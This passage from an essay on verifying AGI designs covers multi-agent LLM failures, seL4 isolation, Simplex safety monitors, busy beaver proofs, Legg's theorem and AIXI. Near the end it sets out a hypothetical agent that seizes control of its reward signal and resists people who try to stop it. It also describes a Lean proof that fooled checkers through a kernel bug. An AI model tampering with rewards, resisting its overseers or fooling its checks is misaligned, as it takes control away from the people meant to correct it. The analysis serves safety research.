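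In assume-guarantee terms, the reviewer assumed that the summary mentions every serious harm, but no other module guaranteed this. Trying to formally verify the whole system would have exposed the gap, because the proof that the planner satisfies this assumption would have failed. So Leventov is right that aligned parts are not enough, but the objection doesn't rule out proving that the parts satisfy each other's assumptions.

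To close the gap, though, somebody would have to add a guarantee to the planner's specification that the summary mentions every serious harm, and define "serious harm" precisely. That definition would also be a large part of the specification for a single-block AGI, so splitting the system moved the problem to the interface between planner and reviewer without reducing it.

### Failures in teams of language models

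Developers already build systems in which several language models work together, each with a role such as planner, programmer or tester. These multi-agent systems are the closest existing thing to an AGI made of many parts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) supports Leventov's point in principle, arguing that interaction can make an agent's existing faults more or less common and can cause failures that no agent has alone.

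Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley did the first large study of such failures in 2025, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They analysed more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group comes from the system's design, such as unclear roles or missing constraints. The second arises between agents, for example when they have conflicting objectives or disagree about how far the task has got. The third is inadequate checks on the finished work. The first two groups look a lot like the spacecraft faults, with agents in place of teams of engineers.

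The same paper also reports on research into systems whose agents debate a question until they agree. It is sensible for each agent to give weight to the other agents' opinions, but pressure to agree can lead the group to discard a correct answer that one of them had at the start.

A single error can also pass from agent to agent until the whole system fails, which *AgentAsk* (2025) identified as a basic cause of failure after examining 824 logs message by message. Even a small error rate adds up in a long chain. If each hand-off has a 98% chance of going right, and no later agent corrects a mistake, a chain of 20 hand-offs succeeds 67% of the time. So although a chain takes the least work to verify, every hand-off in it matters.

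Success rates can be very low. *MASIF* (2026) assembled 1,828 recorded runs, many of them from Cemri's collection. Magentic-One succeeded in 52 of 165 runs on general-assistant tasks, a web-browsing system in 71 of 680, and a research system in 4 of 100. But these figures are poor evidence of the effect of dividing the work, because the underlying models were weak by current standards (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Qwen3-8B) and might have failed just as often alone.

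Comparisons with single agents are more informative. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a 2026 finding by Xu and colleagues that, on the tasks they tested, one agent with the same tools and retrieved information often did as well as a multi-agent system or better, at much lower cost. This suggests that developers who care only about performance will often have no reason to divide a system into agents, though others may still want separate parts for safety.

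Verifying such a system also requires knowing what can go wrong, and the list of known failures keeps growing. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, where developers report problems with software they are building and maintaining, and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart among Cemri's 14. When the researchers checked 50 cases individually, they judged that 39 did not fit Cemri's scheme. This is partly a difference in scope, since Cemri's scheme makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, while the GitHub cases include faults in building and integrating the software. Still, a specification that ruled out all 14 of Cemri's failure types would not have covered most of the GitHub cases.

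The case for a many-part AGI depends on people being able to see what passes between the parts. In these systems they can, because the agents write to each other in ordinary language and the software keeps a record. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) tested how well people can find a fault in such records. Three annotators with software engineering backgrounds, who had practised on examples, each picked the step where they thought a run went wrong. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. They agreed less about the kind of failure, with an agreement score of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

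That is a respectable result, and far better than anyone could do by reading weights. Some of the remaining disagreement is also reasonable rather than careless. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably blame different steps because they have different ideas of how the system should have approached the task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact.

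In the communication channel, by contrast, it is clear which module is at fault. If Output emits an item twice, Output has broken its guarantee. The language-model teams have no such guarantees, only English instructions about each agent's role. People can read these interfaces, but they provide no precise assumptions about the agents on which to base a proof.

Drexler and Conjecture both want more disciplined designs than these, so the failures are only partial evidence against their proposals. Some of the interfaces they need could be precise. For example, a rule that the executor may spend at most $100 and message only addresses on an approved list can be as exact as the rule for the channel, and ordinary code can enforce it whatever the planner's weights contain. But the reviewer depends on a rule that the planner must mention every serious harm, and no one has yet found a way to state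 that rule as exactly.

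## Relying on a small verified part

Ordinary code can hold an AGI to a spending limit, no matter how large and opaque the rest of the system is, as long as the code and the machine it runs on are correct. This suggests that, instead of simplifying the whole design, engineers can arrange a system so that a guarantee depends only on a small trusted base, and then verify that base.

### A helicopter under attack

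Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional attackers working for the US defence research agency DARPA broke into its software. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they chose.

The helicopter has two main computers: a flight computer that flies it, and a mission computer that communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as a camera. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, with the security-critical code in one partition and older, untrusted software in another. The untrusted part included a whole Linux system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't access memory outside itself.

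The researchers first developed this approach on a quadcopter. Its cryptography component is the only route from the radio, the camera software and Linux to the flight computer, and it forwards only commands it can authenticate. seL4's integrity theorem means Linux can't bypass this component, even if an attacker controls Linux completely. The trusted base for the requirement "only authenticated commands reach the flight computer" therefore includes seL4, the cryptography component and the hardware, but not Linux or the camera software.

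It also includes the settings that tell seL4 which program may access what. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and one wrong entry could open a path around the cryptography component. The researchers therefore built a tool that takes a diagram of the components and generates both the settings and a proof that they match the diagram.

DARPA's red team then attacked the rebuilt vehicles. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report that the attackers had all the design documents, analysis results, source code and binaries. They also had full administrator access to the Linux virtual machine, as if they had already broken in through the camera. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they could run their own programs there but never disrupted the vehicles. In February 2017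 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems, but the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system secure. The test was still demanding, because the attackers started with more access than most real attackers would have, and the same team had beaten the earlier version.

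But the guarantee is narrow. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so the software would pass on an order to crash. The helicopter's flight computer also ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer shields the flight computer from the outside world. If the requirement were that the helicopter does not crash, the trusted base would have to include VxWorks, the flight-control program, the person at the ground station and any AGI that planned the missions.

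### How many Linux flaws would isolation remove?

One helicopter gives little idea of how often isolation would help. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how often it would help in Linux. The Linux kernel has about 26 million lines of code because device drivers, file systems and network software all run inside it. They have complete control of the machine, so a flaw in any of them can expose everything on it. seL4 has about 9,000 lines and leaves those services to separate programs.

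The researchers took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public register had rated critical (at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale) by late 2017. They imagined an operating system built on seL4 that has all of Linux's functions but gives each service only the access it needs. For each vulnerability, they asked what an attacker could do on this system to a bug-free application that uses the network, stores files and shows output on a screen. Two authors judged each case independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three cases had too little information to classify.

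| Effect of the small-kernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation removes the threat | 33 | 29% |
| Isolation and a verified kernel remove it | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only shut down a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

A faulty driver for wireless USB devices is typical of the first row. An attacker could send it a malformed message to overwrite memory in the Linux kernel and perhaps take over the machine. If the driver were a separate program, the attacker would gain only the driver's limited access. A flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver falls in the last row, because the driver needs a hardware connection that an attacker can also use to replace the phone's startup software, which runs before the kernel.

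Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 38% that would still let an attacker steal or alter data, so the 40% that would disappear is a better measure of what the design achieves. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. They were also judging an operating system that nobody had built and an application designed, unlike most, to trust its services as little as possible. Heiser, who helped to create seL4, had an interest in the result.

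Isolation removes 29% of the vulnerabilities and verification another 11%, but the 11% understates what verification adds. Isolation works only if the kernel enforces it, and Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial operating systems with small, unverified kernels. A flaw of that kind could undo the benefits in the first row too.

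### A checker that accepts proofs from anyone

seL4 limits what untrusted software can do. A proof checker places no limits on how an untrusted author works, and examines only the result.

In a simplified checker, a proof is a numbered list of statements. Each one must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. One such rule is that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". Suppose line 12 is "Q" and cites lines 4 and 9. The checker looks up those lines and compares the symbols. If they contain "P" and "if P then Q", it goes on to line 13. Otherwise, it rejects the proof.

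Finding the proof might have taken a mathematician ten years or an AI system a month of failed attempts, but checking it takes only one pass through the finished list. The trusted base is the checker, its axioms and rules, and the machine that runs it. As in the Signal project, people still have to read the theorem and its definitions, but not the proof.

A checker can have bugs too, and Klein and colleagues list the soundness of their proof tools among the assumptions behind seL4's verification. Since a checker can be small, one remedy is to verify the checker itself, as researchers have done for the proof assistants Milawa and Candle.

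The same approach works for some ordinary programs. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes how to use a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. A small verified component holds the list. It lets the fast program rearrange the numbers but not add, delete or change any, so [1, 0, 1] can never become [0, 0, 1]. When the program finishes, the component goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the list is out of order or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and Sha points out that it would be even if a human did the fast sorting.

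### Sha's formula

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general argument in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Some engineers thought several independently written versions of a program would be safer than one, because different teams would make different mistakes. Sha replied that a project has to pay for every version out of its budget.

The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Sha's, gives his three assumptions. More complex software is harder to make reliable, the last bugs take more effort to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula that fits the first two is

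R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Making a program twice as complex therefore does as much damage as halving the effort.

The University of Illinois' *Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017), from the same course, applies the formula to a program that fails once in ten years on average. Its chance of running for a year without failure is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. Now suppose three teams share the same budget, each writes a version, and the system follows the majority. Each team has a third of the effort, so each version's chance drops to r = e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. The chance that at least two of the three work is

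r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 83.3%.

The three versions together are less reliable than one version that gets the whole budget.

Sha's solution is to add a backup that meets only the critical requirements. In a car with power steering, the critical requirement is that the driver can still steer if the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that. Suppose the backup is a tenth as complex as the main program. Over 15 years, the main program alone has a 22.3% chance of never failing, and the backup has an 86.1% chance. The chance that at least one of them works throughout is

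1 − (1 − 0.223)(1 − 0.861) = 89.2%.

This calculation favors using a backup because it assumes the backup has a full budget of its own. The table instead applies the formula to a fixed total budget, split equally between the main program and the backup. In the third row, a perfect test, rather than a majority vote, picks a working version.

| Arrangement | No failure in 1 year | No failure in 15 years |
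|---|---|---|
| One complex version | 90% | 22% |
| Three complex versions, majority vote | 83% | 0.04% |
| Three complex versions, perfect test | 98% | 3% |
| One complex version and a simple backup | 99.6% | 75% |

Over 15 years, the simple backup is by far the best use of the money. It provides nearly all the reliability in the last row, since the complex program on half the budget has only a 5% chance of lasting that long. In this model, a designer would include the complex program for its performance and rely on the backup for safety.

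The formula is a convenient assumption, and nobody should read the percentages as forecasts. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the system always notices when the main program has failed. If it notices only with probability p, the chance of success is

r₁ + p(1 − r₁)r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the main program and the backup. In the 89.2% example, a p of one half lowers the result to 56%. If p is zero, the backup adds nothing, and the result is the main program's own 22.3%.

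### When to switch

In a machine such as an aircraft, it would be too late to act once a failure was obvious. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore has a complex controller, a simple one, and a monitor that selects which one has control.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of the 2001 paper, Foo compares the switching problem to stopping a car before it hits a wall. Suppose the simple controller can only brake, which slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. At v metres per second, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second and 56 metres at 30. For each command from the complex controller, the monitor works out the car's resulting position and speed, and allows the command only if the car would still have room to stop. Otherwise the simple controller brakes.

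The states from which the simple controller can always recover form its recovery region. For many machines, engineers can describe part of that region as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each measurement such as position or speed. Once the machine is inside, the simple controller will keep it there and bring it back to its target. If x is the list of current measurements and P is a table of numbers that engineers work out beforehand, the monitor checks whether

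xᵀPx ≤ 1.

With four measurements, this calculation takes about 20 multiplications, whether the complex controller has a thousand lines or a trillion weights. But it depends on a correct model of the machine. For example, a car on ice would need far more than 25 metres to stop.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha calls the older controller simple even though it may not be short. He measures complexity by how many states people still have to check, so a program they have already verified and can use unchanged has none left. By this measure, the length of an AGI's source code matters less than how much of its behaviour remains unchecked.

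Engineers have begun to use Simplex with learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how to build it around deep-learning components in two applications. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports tests on a path-following robot, first in simulation and then on physical hardware. The monitor kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples made mistakes. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

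With this protection, the learned controller can operate only where the simple controller could recover. Foo expects this to restrict it little, since a simple controller usually has the larger stable region. The robot researchers treat it as a serious limit, and they enlarged the region by letting the monitor choose among several simple controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority, without trying to make the controller itself fully verifiable.

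### Outputs that people can and cannot check

In all these designs, the small part must recognise or prevent the bad outcome using a test simple enough to verify. The test need not depend on the untrusted part's reasons. In Sha's example, a pump gives a hospital patient morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but a dose limit prevents an overdose whether the patient presses the button out of pain or confusion.

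People could verify some of an AGI's outputs without understanding the AGI. Suppose an AGI writes a compiler and a formal proof that the compiler never changes what a program does. People can run the proof through a checker before they use the compiler. The proof's guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the AGI's source code or on whether anyone can read its weights. However, the checker detects only invalid proofs. If the AGI found a valid proof that a widely used cipher is easy to break, the checker would accept it, even though publishing it could do great harm.

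Now suppose a government asks the same AGI how to reform its pension system, and the advice has a flaw that will leave today's 40-year-olds short of money at 70. No simple test of the text would reveal the flaw when the advice arrives. A serious test would need a model of wages, birth rates and politics over the next 30 years, and that model would become part of the trusted base. Waiting for the harm to appear doesn't work either, because by then no backup can give people back 30 years of saving. In Sha's terms, p is close to zero, so the system is about as reliable as the advice.

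The government could make part of the problem checkable, for example by having a verified program reject any payment above a fixed amount, which would cap the reform's yearly cost. But a plan can stay under the cap every year and still leave people poor at 70. To guarantee that the advice is sound, people would have to verify the AGI that gave it, with its source code and all its weights in the trusted base.

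## Why short programs can be hard to check

When no small checker can judge an AGI's advice, people have to verify the AGI itself. A compact design would at least give them less source code to read, but being able to read a program is no guarantee of being able to prove anything about it. Mathematicians have struggled for decades with this one:

```
while x != 1:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
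    else:
        x = 3*x + 1
```

One short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. It stops when it reaches 1. From 6 it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2. From 27 it takes 111 steps, according to Scientific American. Lothar Collatz devised the procedure in 1937, and the Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number. People have tested all numbers up to at least 2 billion trillion, as Brubaker reports in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, but a larger number could be an exception.

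The specification, "this program always stops", is even shorter than the code. In seL4, longer code and larger specifications were associated with longer proofs, so by that pattern this program should be easy to verify.

ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on open mathematics, lists the full conjecture as open, although AI systems have settled many old problems recently. The site does have a partial result from September 2026, a Lean-checked proof by Lech Mazur that a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. For 27 that limit would be 34 steps, and 27 takes longer. The fraction may be tiny, and the theorem leaves open whether all the other numbers ever reach 1.

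In July 2026, Lean briefly accepted a disproof of the conjecture that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore gives less protection against an author who is trying to fool both.

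### Five-state machines

The busy beaver problem is about how much even smaller programs can do. It concerns Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a few states. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, except for one entry that makes the machine halt.

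The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when started on a tape full of 0s. To find it, somebody has to determine whether each n-state machine ever halts.

A five-state Turing machine has a table of only ten entries. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum for five-state machines that halt. An online group, mostly people without academic posts, proved it in 2024.

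In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) reduced nearly 17 trillion possible tables to 181,385,789 by removing duplicates and treating tables as the same if they differed only in entries the machine never reaches. They then wrote deciders, programs that can each prove whether machines of a certain kind halt. Rocq checked that the deciders were correct and ran them.

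No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. The proof for one of them, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long, or about 700 lines for each entry in its table, compared with 19 lines of proof per line of code for seL4. Another of the thirteen, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine step by step.

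The finished proof has about 38,000 lines, but anyone who trusts Rocq needs to read only a 121-line file with the theorem and its definitions. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean in July 2026, and the translation was complete by the end of the month.

### Antihydra

One of the six-state machines is called Antihydra. Its table has twelve entries, and nobody has proved whether it halts. A program in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reproduces its behaviour, and fits in a few lines:

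```
h, c = 8, 0
while c != -1:
    if h % 2 == 0:
        c += 2
    else:
        c -= 1
    h += h // 2
```

At each step, h grows by half of itself, rounded down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. The counter c goes up by 2 when h is even and down by 1 when h is odd. The program halts only if c reaches −1, which would require more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Proving that the program runs forever means proving one invariant, that c never falls below 0.

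Researchers are confident that this is true. Suppose that h were odd or even at random, like a coin flip, and let P(c) be the chance that the counter ever reaches −1 from its present value. Since the next value is equally likely to be c − 1 or c + 2,

P(c) = ½P(c − 1) + ½P(c + 2),

and the solution is about 0.618^(c+1). Researchers have simulated 2³⁸ steps, about 275 billion, and c is now above 2³⁷. The chance of halting would then be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

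This is not a proof, because h isn't random. The starting value of 8 determines every later value, and nobody knows how to show that odd numbers never build up a large enough lead. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does.

People understand exactly how Antihydra works but haven't proved whether it halts. They understand the five-state champion equally well. Brubaker explains that it repeatedly replaces a number x with (5x + 18)/3 or (5x + 22)/3, depending on the remainder when x is divided by 3, and halts when the remainder is 2. From 0 it eventually reaches 12,284 and halts. Running the champion is enough to prove that it halts, but no finite run could prove that Antihydra never does. Safety requirements are more like the Antihydra problem, because they usually concern what a system must never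 do. The developers of a readable AGI could know every rule it follows and still be unable to prove that it never does something terrible.

AI systems have helped settle many other six-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues reported about 1,214 undecided machines in 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reported 999 at the end of August 2026. The wiki's count fell to 797 a month later, largely because of AI solvers, and to 608 by 30 October. In late November, however, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still described the six-state problem as unsolved and said that solving it would require an answer to a Collatz-like problem.

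### Short programs with enormous proofs

Success with open problems in general has been uneven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, and that OpenAI described 63% of those results as complete solutions.

*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which grew to more than 250,000 pages.

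Two months earlier, Joseph Shunia had published a 120-state Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If his construction is right, the new proof shows that this machine runs forever. The machine's table has 240 entries, and the proof has about 70,000 lines for each one. A shorter proof may exist, but for now this is an extreme example of a short program with a one-line requirement whose proof is too long for any person to read.

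For some programs, even unlimited AI progress would not produce a proof, by the usual rules of mathematics, of whether they halt. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. In September 2026, a Twitter user working with GPT-6 Astra reported a 256-state machine with the same problem for ZFC, a slightly stronger set of axioms.

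Programs like these may be rare. Only 13 of the 181 million five-state machines needed individual proofs, and people built the Riemann and ZF machines specifically to encode hard problems. Unlike a typical short program, though, an AGI would have to handle almost any problem people gave it, and a question about its future behaviour could depend on the answer to one of those problems.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

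Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and is nontrivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. A program's behaviour here means the output it gives for each input, or its failure to give one.

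No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print a forbidden message. Given any program P with its input built in, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the message. The new program prints the message exactly when P halts, so a checker that worked on every program could be used to decide whether any P halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

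The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as they did for seL4 and the five-state machines. A checker can also get around this limit by sometimes returning "don't know". Developers could then refuse to run any program the checker did not approve, though this would exclude some safe programs.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all, but even a thousand bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ states. A trained network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input always stops, so the theorem doesn't explain why such networks are hard to verify in practice.

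### Legg's theorem

An AGI also has to learn. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit on how simple a powerful learner can be. His predictors are programs that read the first bits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

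Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given predictor p by making each bit the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. Every prediction is wrong, so p never learns the sequence. For example, if p starts by predicting 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

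The sequence is also barely more complex than p. A program can generate it by running p and reversing each guess, which adds only a fixed number of bits, c. If K(p) is the complexity of the predictor, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Since it does not learn this one, the sequence must have a complexity above n. Therefore

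n < K(p) + c, or K(p) > n − c.

Legg also proved that we cannot use mathematics to identify very powerful predictors. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then output that predictor. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n, so the predictor it outputs would also have low complexity. But the theorem requires the predictor to have a complexity of about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 bits (125 bytes, or about two lines of text) for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

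The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that take an extremely long time to compute, so it limits compact AGI designs much less than it seems to. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning is.

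Legg also describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all large n. After reading n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and continues for at least one more bit, then guesses the next bit from the first of them. Eventually it settles on a program that is always right. The predictor is far too slow to use, since after 100 bits it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Still, it shows that a short program can learn any sequence that could matter in practice, given enough time and data.

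The theorem also does not limit how complex a short learner can become. It applies to the complexity of the predictor's program before the predictor has seen any of the sequence. The predictor can store something far more complex as it learns, because the extra information comes from the data, as it does in microgpt.

### Learners that end up looking like noise

Cole Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but in *Glass box learners want to be black box* he expects it to learn and rewrite itself until it "looks like noise". He calls the argument intuitive speculation with some mathematical support.

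Part of that support comes from data compression. A fully compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that understood a great deal might also look random to an outsider. Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, by which some problems have a much faster program for every program that solves them. A commenter on his post explained that the speedup comes from replacing long calculations with stored answers, so the faster programs have more to store.

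Wyeth also applies Legg's theorem to trained language models. Because these models can pick up patterns from the text in a prompt, he treats the trained model, rather than the short program that trained it, as the predictor. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem does not strictly apply, because no language model learns every sequence up to a high complexity.

Wyeth also doubts that a simple algorithm would make its goal easier to identify. Language models have a simple training objective, predicting the next token, but a model trained this way may come to pursue something else. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence would have the same problem. He concludes that safety has to be a property of the design, and that writing the shortest possible AGI program does not by itself help.

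The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's tweet argued against this kind of pessimism, saying that developers can restrict how they build a program so that it never contains a problem like the Collatz conjecture.

If a programmer adds a counter to the Collatz program and makes the loop stop after 1,000 steps, anyone can prove that the program always stops, without knowing any number theory. The new version is longer than the original but much easier to verify. However, it stops before finishing on any starting number that needs more than 1,000 steps. The Cogent language applies the same idea to larger programs.

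MIRI's early plan applied a similar rule to a self-modifying AGI, which would need a new proof each time it rewrote itself. Such a proof could hold even if the new version looked like noise, so even if Wyeth is right that advanced learners will be unreadable, people may still be able to prove things about them.

Such a rule would require the AGI to reject every improvement it could not prove safe, and nobody knows whether enough improvements would be left to make it useful. Gradient descent, by contrast, keeps whatever weights lower the loss, whether or not anyone can prove anything about them. The reply therefore supports restricting how an AGI is built, but a design restricted in this way need not be short.

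### What people can work out about AIXI

Another commenter told Wyeth, "Being well understood isn't sufficient. Often it just means you know how the AI ..." That would still be worth knowing before anyone built the AI, and AIXI shows how a compact definition can help people find out.

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It considers every program q that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that do not fit what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A plan specifies what to do after any possible series of observations. AIXI follows the plan with the highest value of

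Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, plan),

where the sum covers the remaining programs and R is the total reward that q would produce under that plan, up to a fixed final step.

Nobody can run AIXI, because that would require determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. But its definition fits on one line and specifies how it forms beliefs and chooses actions, so people can reason about what it would do.

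Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reasoned this way about advanced agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagined a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The designers want the agent to raise the number by improving the world.

Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card with "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the camera hypothesis is right, and the agent can then get the highest reward by keeping the card there. To make sure the card stays there for as long as possible, the agent would try to stop people from removing it, and would use as much energy and other resources as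 it could to protect it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the consequences would probably be catastrophic.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, and it must plan rationally when it is uncertain, which includes seeing the value of an experiment. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. The agent must lose little by running the experiment. Taking control of its reward must be possible, and the agent must be capable enough to defeat people who try to stop it.

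AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition. Whether it meets the assumption about bias depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose that the box shows 0.5 on average, and that the agent loses 0.5 once if the experiment fails and gains 0.5 at every later step if it succeeds. If the program for the intended hypothesis is b bits shorter, that hypothesis gets 2ᵇ times as much weight, and the experiment is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 2ᵇ steps left. The table assumes one step per second.

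| Bias towards the intended hypothesis | Time the agent needs ahead of it |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |

If designers could give the intended hypothesis an advantage of 40 bits, AIXI would have no reason to try this experiment within a human lifetime. Nobody knows how to do that for a real goal such as human wellbeing, which is probably harder to describe than the signal a sensor sends. But the calculation shows that a safer design would have to change how strongly the agent favors the intended hypothesis.

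Proofs about compact designs can also be encouraging. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter, with Badri Vellambi, described a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens. They proved, under certain assumptions, that it would eventually have no incentive to seek power in the outside world.

AIXI is defined to plan for maximum reward, whereas people would first have to find out whether a trained language model does this at all. This is an advantage of compact designs, but a machine that anyone can build may not have it. A practical version of AIXI would have to replace the sum over all programs with something computable, probably a learned model. Conclusions about AIXI would then apply to the practical version only if that model behaved enough like the original formula.

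### Is the smallest circuit for a task safe?

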